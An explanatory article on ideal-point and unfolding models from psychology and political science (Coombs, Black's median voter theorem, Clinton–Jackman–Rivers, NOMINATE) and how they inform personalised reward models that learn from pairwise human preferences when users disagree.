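# Ideal-point models from political science and their use in learning reward models from human preferences

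## Background: learning a reward from comparisons when people disagree

An ideal-point model is a statistical model of choice that places people and options in a common space and assumes that each person prefers the options nearest to their own ideal point. Political scientists use such models to locate legislators from their recorded votes. In the 2020s AI researchers began to build the same assumption into reward models, which score an AI system's responses so that developers can use the scores to train or steer the system. Users disagree about what makes a good response, and an ordinary reward model has no term for that disagreement. Political scientists have long argued over when a fitted position reveals something about a person and when it only summarises the votes, and the same question arises for a user's position in a reward model.

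### From comparisons to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual training sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on human-written answers. They then train a reward model on human judgments of the language model's answers. Last, they adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Most of the judgments are pairwise comparisons, in which a user sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. People often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer.

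Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using contractors' choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Developers now also use reward models to filter and rerank responses and to evaluate systems automatically, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

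The reward model usually starts as a language model without its final layer. The remaining layers turn a prompt and a response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). A new final layer combines these numbers into one score.

To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses A and B to one prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a user picks A is

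$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. A gap of 3 raises it to 0.95, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training infers the scores from the picks. An optimiser adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded picks as probable as possible under the formula. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, each pick of A contributes a factor of 0.73 to the likelihood of the data, and each pick of B contributes 0.27. If enough users pick B, the optimiser will close the gap between the scores or reverse it.

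The link function turns a difference in score into a probability. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, require that it increase with the difference and that the probabilities of picking A and of picking B sum to one. The Bradley–Terry model uses the S-shaped logistic curve. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes normally distributed errors of judgment, uses a slightly different S-shaped curve.

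### One reward for users who disagree

The formula has no term for the user. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method treats users as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy measurements of a common truth. Some conflict is noise, since people misread and make slips. But suppose that 60 per cent of users want short answers, 40 per cent want long ones, and everybody always chooses accordingly. A single reward fits the pooled comparisons best when it predicts a 0.6 probability of choosing the short answer. This requires the short answer's reward to be higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The scores would be the same if all users were identical and each picked the short answer 60 per cent of the time.

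The last stage of training can turn this small gap into a large difference in behaviour. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high reward. A language model that at first gives short and long answers equally often ends up giving short answers 60 per cent of the time with $\beta=1$, and 98 per cent of the time with $\beta=10$. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which users split 51 to 49 between two answers. A system that always gives the more popular answer displeases 49 per cent of users every time, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity displeases every user about half the time.

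With three responses, a single reward can even misrepresent what the majority wants. Suppose the 60 per cent rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last, while the other 40 per cent rank the medium answer first, the long one second and the short one last.

| Response | Chosen over short | Chosen over medium | Chosen over long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
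| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If users compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.30 for medium, 0 for short and −1.24 for long. The medium answer gets the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of users would choose it over the short one, whereas the true share is 40 per cent.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved in general that when the data are unlimited and the scores unrestricted, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by the average in the last column, which voting theorists call the Borda count. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the user is. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off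 students, who see little use in information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the information out, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need it.

Whether such a compromise is a fault depends on the use. Someone who must publish one answer for everyone could reasonably choose the one that most people find acceptable. A chatbot answers each user separately, so there is much less reason for it to give an average answer.

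This kind of disagreement is common in real data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged the same pairs of responses. Where at least one annotator had more than a slight preference, annotators favoured different responses in 39 per cent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. Length was a cause in 38 per cent of the disagreements in the first dataset and 44 per cent in the second. For example, annotators disagreed over responses of 356 and 53 words to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift.

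Standard reward models scored two responses almost as far apart when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues fitted one such model to helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.34 points where they strongly preferred opposite responses.

### A position for each user

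One way to handle disagreement is to let users differ only in reliability. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward gap by a separate number for each user, larger for those whose choices follow the reward closely. A positive multiplier changes how erratic a user's choices are, but it cannot turn a preference for short answers into a preference for long ones, so it does not help the 40 per cent.

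Users who want different things need different rewards, but a separate reward model for each would take far more comparisons than one person supplies. Researchers therefore share most of the model among users. In the standard arrangement described in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), all users share one representation of the responses, and each user has personal weights on it. Barreto and colleagues built a model of this type by learning a set of general features from many people's comparisons and then freezing them. Fitting a new user's weights then takes only a few comparisons. The data must record which comparisons came from the same person. The number of people also matters, because with a fixed group of raters, Barreto and colleagues' bound on the prediction error never shrinks to zero, however many comparisons each rater contributes.

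An ideal-point model represents each user by a position, rather than by weights as Barreto and colleagues do. If responses are placed on a line by length, the two necklace answers are at 53 and 356 words. A user whose ideal point is 80 words is 27 words away from the short answer and 276 from the long one. For a user whose ideal point is 300 words, the distances are 247 and 56. The first user therefore prefers the short answer and the second prefers the long one, and the model explains both choices without attributing the disagreement to noise. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, but $r_A$ and $r_B$ are now the individual user's scores for the two responses, which fall as distance from the ideal point grows. In a working system, the space may have many dimensions that nobody has labeled in advance, so the fitting procedure has to learn both the dimensions and the positions from the choices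 and the embeddings.

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the idea in 1950 as a way to analyse rankings, and political scientists later adapted it to roll-call votes, which record each legislator's yea or nay. In an early machine-learning version from 2012, Aaron Wilson and co-workers treated reward as the distance to an unknown target behaviour. Christiano and colleagues note that Wilson's team tested it only on simulated feedback. The more recent reward model PAL places users and responses in one space.

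### What comparisons leave open

A model is identified if different parameter values always imply different probabilities for the data, so that enough data could tell them apart. The Bradley–Terry model is not identified, because its probabilities depend only on the gap between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 probability of picking A as scores of 2 and 1. Adding any constant to every response's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the constant, and developers have to choose it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

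The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because users only compare responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, encountered this problem when they combined several reward models. A cautious method is to take the lowest score that any model gives a response, but that score is meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary constant, so they added a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that if users compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for scoring a particular poem above a particular program.

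Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the application at hand. By that standard, the constant is harmless when training a language model. Adding $c$ to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies all their weights by the same $e^{\beta c}$, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The constant can change the result when scores are compared across prompts.

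Other identification problems are more serious because they leave open which answer is better. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers users who do not always look closely and whose default tendencies influence their picks. The log odds of a pick then equal the reward gap, scaled by attention, plus the default. In the example above, the log odds of a short pick were 0.41. With full attention, a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of the short answer and no default would give that value. So would a reward gap of zero with a default of 0.41 towards the short answer, or a gap of 1 in favour of the long answer with a default of 1.41 towards the short one. These explanations imply different rankings of the two answers, and more comparisons of the same type cannot distinguish between them without an outside restriction on attention or the defaults.

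Pooled comparisons also do not show how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues observe that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that splits evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart. This is a good reason to record who made each choice, whatever form the personalised model takes.

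### Prediction and interpretation

A reward model predicts well if it gives high probability to choices outside its training data. Its parameters are meaningful if they correspond to a feature of the people or the responses, such as a user's taste for brevity. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labelers outside its training group with 69.6 per cent accuracy, not far below the 72.6 per cent rate at which training labelers agreed with each other. This accuracy does not show what the score measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, accordingly recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and advises against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

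The two standards differ in the same way for an ideal-point model. If a developer uses a user's position only to decide which response to show, any set of positions that gives accurate predictions will do. But if the developer concludes from the positions that a user dislikes long answers, or that two users share the same values, the conclusion must hold under every other set of positions that fits equally well. For the conclusion about length, someone must also check, with evidence from outside the model, that the dimension represents length and not something correlated with it.

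Reward models that predict equally well on familiar data can also score unfamiliar responses differently. This problem is separate from the unknown constant, which changes no predictions. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each, which differed only in their random seeds. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest models on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when the models were used to pick the best of 16 new responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose differently more than half the time.

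*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar effect on values. Reward models built on different base models favoured different values even when the source and quantity of the preference data were the same, and the differences came from the pretrained models. A user's position fitted on top of such an embedding may therefore reflect the base model as well as the user.

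## The ideal point: preferences that peak and fall away

When answers are ordered by length, a user's liking for them rises up to the ideal point and falls beyond it. Social scientists call such a preference single-peaked. Someone who wants as much of a thing as possible has a preference with no peak. DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg (1987), in *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model*, cite the psychologist J. Douglas Carroll's view that "more is better" suits few things besides money, happiness and health. Models that assume more is always better are called vector models.

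Rankings do not always distinguish a preference that peaks from one that keeps rising. If the longest answer on offer has 400 words, a user whose ideal is 1,000 words and a user who always wants more will both rank the answers from longest to shortest.

### Coombs's unfolding

Coombs's 1950 method, which he developed further in his 1964 book *A Theory of Data*, recovers a common line from people's rankings alone. Suppose that four options, A, B, C and D, lie at 0, 1, 3 and 6, and that a person's ideal point is 2.4. The distances to the options are 2.4, 1.4, 0.6 and 3.6, so the person ranks them C, B, A, D. Coombs imagined a hinge at the ideal point (quoted at length in Busing, 2010, *Advances in multidimensional unfolding*). Folding the left side of the line onto the right puts the options in order of their distance from the hinge, which is the person's ranking. The analyst starts with one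 folded line per person and has to unfold them into the line they share.

A person is indifferent between two options when their ideal point lies halfway between them. Four options make six pairs, whose midpoints here are 0.5, 1.5, 2, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. The midpoints divide the line into seven intervals, and everyone whose ideal point lies within the same interval ranks the options the same way.

| Ideal point | Ranking | Pair that swaps at the upper end |
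|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | ABCD | A and B |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | BACD | A and C |
| 1.5 to 2 | BCAD | B and C |
| 2 to 3 | CBAD | A and D |
| 3 to 3.5 | CBDA | B and D |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | CDBA | C and D |
| Above 4.5 | DCBA | – |

Four options have 24 possible rankings, so the model rules out 17 of them. Nobody can rank B last, for example, because either A or C is always farther away. With $n$ options, a given line allows $n(n-1)/2+1$ rankings, which for ten options is 46 out of more than 3.6 million.

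The ranking CBAD also says something about distance. A person who gives it is nearer to C than to B, so the ideal point lies to the right of the midpoint of B and C. The same person is nearer to A than to D, so the ideal point lies to the left of the midpoint of A and D. Both can be true only if $(B+C)/2 < (A+D)/2$, which rearranges to

$$D-C > B-A.$$

The gap from C to D must therefore be larger than the gap from A to B. If the gap from A to B were larger, the two midpoints would change places and the ranking BCDA would appear instead of CBAD. We can thus tell which gap is wider from the rankings alone, without anyone supplying a number.

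Van Schuur (1985), in *Techniques for secondary analysis*, describes a real case in which psychologists ranked four statements about what shapes people: (A) their environment, (B) their understanding of their situation, (C) their emotions, and (D) their inborn characteristics. They produced six different rankings, all of which fit a single line from nurture to nature with the statements in that order. One of the rankings was CBAD, which implies that emotions and inborn characteristics lie farther apart on that line than environment and understanding.

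Rankings still don't determine the exact distances between options. Options at 0, 1, 10 and 12 allow the same seven rankings as options at 0, 1, 3 and 6. Coombs therefore placed his scale between an ordinal scale, which gives only order, and an interval scale, which gives the relative sizes of all the gaps. More options allow more comparisons of gaps. *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding* (van Blokland-Vogelesang, 1993) reports that the midpoints between options can fall in two different orders with four options, 12 with five, and more than four billion with nine.

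The inference about gaps also requires liking to fall equally fast on both sides of the ideal point. Single-peaked preferences don't have to be symmetric in this way, and they allow eight rankings of the four options, including both CBAD and BCDA. Even with the options at 0, 1, 3 and 6, a person near B who minds a step to the left much more than a step to the right could rank them BCDA. If some people in a group rank the options CBAD and others BCDA, their preferences may all be single-peaked, but no placement of the options in the order A, B, C, D explains both rankings by distance from each person's ideal point.

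Hettmansperger and Thomas point out in *Estimation of J Scales for Unidimensional Unfolding* that one person's ranking is not enough to determine the order of the options on the line. The ranking CBAD could come from someone in the middle of the line ABCD or from someone at the left end of the line CBAD. Telling which line is right requires other people's rankings.

### Voters and candidates on a line

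Economists had used a similar model since 1929, when Harold Hotelling analysed two sellers choosing where to stand along a street. Each gains customers by moving towards the other, so both end up in the middle. Hotelling suggested that competing political parties do much the same, and in 1957 Anthony Downs built a general theory of party competition on this idea.

In 1948, Duncan Black proved the median voter theorem. If an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences over policies on a line, the median voter's ideal point beats every other policy in a majority vote. Against a policy to its left, it wins the votes of the median voter and everyone to the median voter's right, who together form a majority. The same argument applies to policies to its right.

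When all voters rank the options by distance on one line, the median voter's whole ranking is also the majority's. Van Blokland-Vogelesang credits this result to Coombs and Leo Goodman in 1954. If the example above has five voters, at 0.2, 1.7, 2.4, 3.2 and 5, the median voter is at 2.4 and ranks the options CBAD. Three of the five prefer C to B, four prefer B to A, and three prefer A to D.

When voters don't share a common line on which to place the options, majority preferences can form a cycle. If three voters rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each option is ranked last by one voter, which cannot happen on a common line because the middle option is never the farthest from any voter's ideal point.

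The users in the earlier example with short, medium and long answers fit on a line, and the median user likes short answers best. The pooled reward model nevertheless scored the medium answer highest. A pooled reward model can therefore depart from majority opinion even when preferences are single-peaked.

These theories use known positions to work out who wins, whereas unfolding infers the positions from preferences. The statistical model of recorded votes later combined the two approaches.

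### More than one dimension

Bennett and Hays extended unfolding to several dimensions in 1960. In their example, each hobby has a position on several attributes, each person has an ideal value for every attribute, and people rank hobbies by their straight-line distance from that ideal. In 1970, Otto Davis, Melvin Hinich and Peter Ordeshook set out a model of elections with multiple dimensions, so that it could include issues, style and party identification together.

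Extra dimensions make the model more realistic, but they also let it fit more rankings. Four options on a line allow 7 of the 24 possible rankings. In a plane they allow at most 18, and in three dimensions they can allow all 24. Any rankings of $m$ options by $n$ people fit perfectly in a space with $\min(n, m-1)$ dimensions. *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2025) extended this theorem from two familiar ways of measuring distance to a much larger family. A perfect fit in that many dimensions is no evidence that people choose by nearness, because random rankings would fit as well.

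The evidence from politics is mixed. Researchers there usually allow one to three dimensions. In 2012 Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann compared 12 models of voter behaviour with data on three-candidate elections, and the spatial model fit the data best. However, the best of the 12 models may still fit poorly, and Zeitlin and Coupette cite a growing body of work that finds that the spatial model fits poorly in few dimensions.

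An extra dimension may not represent an issue that people care about. In *Bayesian Metric Multidimensional Scaling*, Bakker and Poole (2011) unfolded the ratings that 1,392 Americans gave political figures in 1968, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They used two dimensions because nearly all earlier analyses had found two, but they suspected that the second partly reflects noise and the general appeal of some figures.

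The model uses the same space for everyone, however many dimensions it has. Van Schuur observes that people may disagree about whether they prefer blondes or brunettes, but unfolding requires them to agree on whether Marilyn is blonde. If one user perceives a response as blunt and another perceives it as honest, a single position for the response misrepresents at least one user's view of it.

### From distances to probabilities

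Coombs's original model does not allow for error. A person who ranks the options ACBD, perhaps by mistake, contradicts the line ABCD. One remedy, used by van Blokland-Vogelesang, is to count the swaps needed to turn each person's ranking into one the line permits, and look for the line that needs the fewest swaps in total. For the line ABCD, the ranking ACBD needs one swap, of B and C. The other remedy is to let distance determine only the probability of a choice.

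Schönemann and Wang (1972), in *An Individual Difference Model for the Multidimensional Analysis of Preference Data*, took the second course by joining unfolding to the Bradley–Terry model. In their model, an option's score for a person is minus the squared distance from that person's ideal point. If $d_{iA}$ and $d_{iB}$ are the distances from person $i$ to options A and B, and the unit of distance is suitably chosen, then

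$$P_i(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{-d_{iA}^2}}{e^{-d_{iA}^2}+e^{-d_{iB}^2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_{iB}^2-d_{iA}^2)}}.$$

For the person at 2.4, the squared distances to B and C are 1.96 and 0.36. The difference is 1.6, so the person chooses C over B with probability 0.83.

Coombs's midpoints still appear in this formula. If two options lie at $a$ and $b$ on a line, with their midpoint at $m$, the log odds that a person at $x$ chooses the first are $2(b-a)(m-x)$. At the midpoint, the log odds are zero and both options are equally likely. As $x$ moves away from the midpoint, the log odds move away from zero at a rate proportional to the gap between the options, so choice probabilities give information about the size of the gap that a ranking does not.

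Zinnes and Griggs (1974), in *Probabilistic, multidimensional unfolding analysis*, put the randomness into the positions instead. Each time a person considers an option, the positions of both person and option vary around their averages according to a normal distribution. The person draws a fresh ideal point for each of the two options and chooses the one whose drawn distance is smaller. In $T$ dimensions, with the unit chosen so that the drawn difference between person and option has a variance of one on each dimension,

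$$P_i(A \text{ over } B)=\Pr\left\{F''_{T,T}(d_{iA}^2,\,d_{iB}^2)\le 1\right\}.$$

Here $F''$ is the doubly noncentral F distribution, which describes the ratio of two such random squared distances, and $d_{iA}$ and $d_{iB}$ are distances between average positions.

The two models can give different probabilities for the same positions. For the person at 2.4, Zinnes and Griggs's formula gives a probability of 0.68 for C over B and 0.80 for A over D. Schönemann and Wang's gives 0.83 and 0.999. Squaring magnifies differences between distant options, so their model makes this person almost certain to choose A over D, the two options the person likes least.

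Schönemann and Wang's formula also requires choices to be very consistent. If a person chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, the formula implies that the person chooses A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In *The wandering ideal point model*, De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo let the ideal point move from one choice to the next, which lowers that minimum to 70 per cent.

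Van Schuur objected that many probabilistic models need each person's probability of choosing one option over another, and few surveys can ask the same question repeatedly. DeSarbo and colleagues addressed this problem with a model that estimates a separate ideal point for each consumer from one round of comparisons. They added normally distributed error to the squared distances, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one, and applied the model to brands of painkiller.

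The reward model *PAL* (2024) likewise takes the squared distances from a user's ideal point to two responses and feeds their difference into its loss function. With a logistic loss, this is Schönemann and Wang's formula, except that a neural network computes the positions of the responses.

Psychometricians are also still developing ideal-point models for surveys, where people at both extremes can disagree with a moderate statement. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) proposes a new model, partly because recent evidence suggests that the curves in the most popular one are too restrictive.

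### Degenerate solutions

Much of the software for unfolding rankings fits a map of people and options to the ranks without using a choice model. It starts from a trial map and replaces each person's ranks with numbers that keep the same order and are as close as possible to that person's distances from the options. It then moves the points to bring the distances closer to those numbers, and repeats both steps. The remaining mismatch is called stress.

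This procedure doesn't let the numbers decrease from one rank to the next, but it lets them all be equal. The program can therefore put all the people at one point and all the options at another. Every distance is then the same, every rank gets that same number, and stress is zero whatever the rankings were. Researchers call such a map degenerate. Another common degenerate map has the people at the centre of a circle and the options around its edge.

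In 1969 Joseph Kruskal and Carroll tried to prevent the collapse by dividing stress by the variance of the distances, which is zero when all distances are equal. Their programs still produced collapsed maps from real data. Jan de Leeuw explained in 1983 that as a map nears the collapse, the mismatch and the variance shrink together and their ratio approaches a finite value, so minimizing the ratio does not keep the program away from the collapse.

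*Avoiding Degeneracy in Multidimensional Unfolding by Penalizing on the Coefficient of Variation* (Busing, Groenen and Heiser, 2005) proves that a fully degenerate solution exists if and only if the program may add a constant to the transformed data. Rankings always permit this, and so do ratings with an arbitrary zero. Degenerate solutions therefore exist even when the data contain no errors, which some researchers had blamed for them.

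Busing's thesis, which includes an adapted version of the 2005 paper, compares several programs on a standard test case in which 42 people, MBA students and their wives, each ranked 15 breakfast items.

| Method | Variance accounted for | Rank correlation | Spread of each person's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by variance (KYST) | 83% | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Less weight on low ranks (GENFOLD) | 100% | 0.52 | 0.00 |
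| New penalty (PREFSCAL) | 81% | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The second method puts each person at the same distance from all 15 items, yet it is perfect by the first measure. The first method gave every rank except the last the same number for 15 of the 42 people, though its result looks respectable. Variance accounted for measures how well the distances match the transformed numbers, so a program can raise it by making those numbers more alike.

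The new penalty uses the coefficient of variation, $v$, which is the standard deviation of the transformed numbers divided by their mean. The program minimises

$$(\text{stress})^{\lambda}\left(1+\frac{\omega}{v^2}\right),$$

where stress is the mean squared mismatch, and $\lambda$ and $\omega$ set the strength of the penalty. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 have the same variance as 11, 12 and 13, but their coefficients of variation are 0.41 and 0.07. With $\omega=0.5$, the factor in brackets is 4 for the first set and 109 for the second, so adding a large constant becomes very costly. For rankings, the program computes this factor for each person and takes the average, so that a few flattened rankings cannot hide among the rest.

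The strength of the penalty needs to be chosen with some care. In simulations with 30 people and 15 options, weak penalties failed to prevent the collapse, while strong ones forced the transformed ranks into equal steps, as if the ranks were measurements. With $\lambda$ and $\omega$ both at 0.5 and error-free rankings, the program recovered the true map from 98 per cent of random starting maps when each person's ranks had their own transformation. When everyone shared one transformation, it succeeded from only 10 per cent of starting maps and needed a well-chosen one. On the breakfast data, the penalised map had two readable dimensions, one separating soft items from hard ones and the other separating fattening items from non-fat ones.

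Van Deun, Groenen and colleagues (2005) argue in *Interpreting degenerate solutions in unfolding by use of the vector model* that the collapsed maps fit well and are still informative if the analyst reads them by rules other than nearness.

Reward models of the Schönemann–Wang type avoid the complete collapse because their link function is fixed in advance. If all distances were equal, the formula would give every choice a probability of 0.5, no better than chance. But the model can still place the responses on a circle with the user near its centre. Suppose the circle has a radius of 100 and the user's ideal point is 0.01 from the centre. Every distance is then between 99.99 and 100.01, yet the squared distances differ by as much as 4, which is enough for a choice probability of 0.98. Such a model could predict choices well while placing the user almost equally far from every response. The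 direction of the user's small offset from the centre would determine which responses the user preferred.

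## From recorded votes to positions

Unfolding starts from rankings or comparisons of options, but a legislature's voting record gives only each member's yea and nay votes. Nobody has measured where a bill, or the law that would stand without it, lies on any scale. Political scientists still estimate a position for every legislator from the votes alone.

In 1958, Duncan MacRae proposed the basic model, in which each legislator has a fixed position in a space and each roll call is a choice between two points in that space. His own scales put legislators in order but did not measure distances, which he called a "crucial gap" between the model and his data.

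Poole and Rosenthal (1983), in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, explain why the most widely used scaling method of the time could not close this gap. The method assumed that everyone always votes for the nearer policy. On a line, each roll call then splits the chamber at a cut-point halfway between the two policies. If one roll call separates Ann from Bob and Carol, and another separates Ann and Bob from Carol, Bob must be in the middle, but we can't tell whether he is closer to Ann or to Carol. Errors in voting supply the missing information, because legislators near a cut-point vote less predictably than those far from it.

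Each legislator votes only once on each roll call, so nobody can observe these probabilities directly. But researchers can estimate them, because each legislator votes on hundreds of roll calls and, in a large chamber, hundreds of legislators vote on each one.

### The quadratic model

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, give the model in its simplest form. Legislator $i$ has an ideal point $x_i$. Roll call $j$ offers a yea policy at $\zeta_j$ and a nay policy at $\psi_j$. The legislator's utility for each is minus the squared distance, plus an error that covers everything else that affects the vote:

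$$U_i(\text{yea})=-(x_i-\zeta_j)^2+\eta_{ij},\qquad U_i(\text{nay})=-(x_i-\psi_j)^2+\nu_{ij}.$$

The legislator votes for whichever has the higher utility. Leaving the errors aside for a moment, the difference between the two utilities is

$$-(x_i-\zeta_j)^2+(x_i-\psi_j)^2.$$

Multiplying out both squares gives

$$-x_i^2+2\zeta_jx_i-\zeta_j^2+x_i^2-2\psi_jx_i+\psi_j^2.$$

The term $x_i^2$ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. What remains is

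$$2(\zeta_j-\psi_j)\,x_i-(\zeta_j^2-\psi_j^2),$$

which is a straight line in $x_i$. The legislator votes yea when this quantity exceeds $\nu_{ij}-\eta_{ij}$, the difference between the two errors. Clinton and colleagues assume that this difference follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Dividing by $\sigma_j$ gives

$$P(\text{yea})=\Phi(\beta_jx_i-\alpha_j),\qquad \beta_j=\frac{2(\zeta_j-\psi_j)}{\sigma_j},\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\zeta_j^2-\psi_j^2}{\sigma_j}.$$

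Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The model is a probit regression, except that $x_i$ is unobserved, so the analyst must estimate it along with the coefficients.

If the errors follow the extreme value distribution, the curve is logistic instead, which gives Schönemann and Wang's formula with yea and nay as the two options. The same cancellation occurs in any reward model that, like PAL, compares a user's squared distances to two responses.

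Suppose the yea policy is at 1, the nay policy is at 0 and $\sigma_j=1$. Then $\beta_j=2$ and $\alpha_j=1$. A legislator at 0 votes yea with probability 0.16, one at 0.5 with probability 0.5, and one at 1 with probability 0.84. A legislator at 2 is farther from the yea policy than the one at 1, but votes yea with probability 0.999. This is because the probability depends on the squared distance to the nay policy minus the squared distance to the yea policy, which is 3 for the legislator at 2 and 1 for the legislator at 1. So each legislator most prefers a policy at their own ideal point, but the probability of a yea vote keeps rising as the ideal point increases.

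### A dividing line without the two policies

Each roll call has three unknown quantities, $\zeta_j$, $\psi_j$ and $\sigma_j$, but the voting probabilities depend on only two numbers, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$. Very different pairs of policies can therefore produce the same probabilities.

| Yea policy | Nay policy | $\sigma_j$ | $\beta_j$ | $\alpha_j$ | Cut-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
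| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The cut-point, where a legislator is equally likely to vote either way, is the same in every row. It is the value of $x_i$ at which $\beta_jx_i-\alpha_j=0$. Clinton and Jackman (2009), in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, show that it equals

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\beta_j}=\frac{\zeta_j^2-\psi_j^2}{2(\zeta_j-\psi_j)}=\frac{\zeta_j+\psi_j}{2},$$

the midpoint of the two policies. In two dimensions the algebra is the same, and the cut-point becomes a line that crosses halfway between the policies at a right angle to the line joining them.

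The votes thus show where the chamber divides and how sharply. A sharp division could mean that the policies were far apart or that there was little error. An analyst can set $\sigma_j$ to 1 and solve for the two policies, but the distance between them then depends on that choice. The legislators' scale also needs a convention, such as placing Senator Kennedy at −1 and Senator Helms at 1.

Educational testers had used the same equation for decades, calling it the two-parameter item response model. In a test, $x_i$ is a student's ability and $P$ is the probability of a right answer. The question's difficulty is $\alpha_j$, and its discrimination, $\beta_j$, measures how sharply it separates weaker students from stronger ones. If $\beta_j$ is zero, ability makes no difference to the answer. Political scientists are mostly interested in the people rather than the questions, which are what mostly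 interest test designers. Roll calls also have no right answer. A positive $\beta_j$ means legislators on the right are more likely to vote yea, and a negative one means they are more likely to vote nay.

This equivalence gave political scientists many existing statistical methods to use. It also means that a good fit is weak evidence that legislators have ideal points, because someone who believed only that they have more or less of a trait called conservatism could write down the same equation.

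### NOMINATE and factor analysis

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known alternative, NOMINATE, in 1982–83. The name is short for "nominal three-step estimation", and Rosenthal invented it, by Poole's account on Voteview. The version called W-NOMINATE gives a policy at distance $d$ from the ideal point a utility of

$$b\,e^{-w^2d^2/2}$$

plus an extreme value error, which leads to a logistic curve. The parameter $b$ sets how strongly position counts relative to error, and $w$ sets how quickly utility falls with distance.

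Poole and Rosenthal chose a bell-shaped utility curve because they expected politicians to care little about small departures from their ideal, a great deal about moderate ones, and little about the difference between two policies that are both very far away. With quadratic utility, by contrast, each further step from the ideal lowers utility by more than the last.

The two shapes differ less within NOMINATE's space than this suggests. Poole, Lewis and colleagues give 0.5 as the starting value of $w$ in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*. With that value, the bell curve is steepest at a distance of 2, the full width of a one-dimensional space that runs from −1 to 1, and begins to flatten only beyond that distance. Clinton and Jackman also note that the bell curve is approximately quadratic near the ideal point, which explains why the two methods usually give almost the same positions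 and differ mostly at the extremes.

The squared terms do not cancel under the bell curve, so NOMINATE can estimate a location for each of the two policies as well as their midpoint. But the estimates of the separate locations depend on the assumed curve. Clinton and Jackman doubt that even a large dataset provides much information about $b$ and $w$ together.

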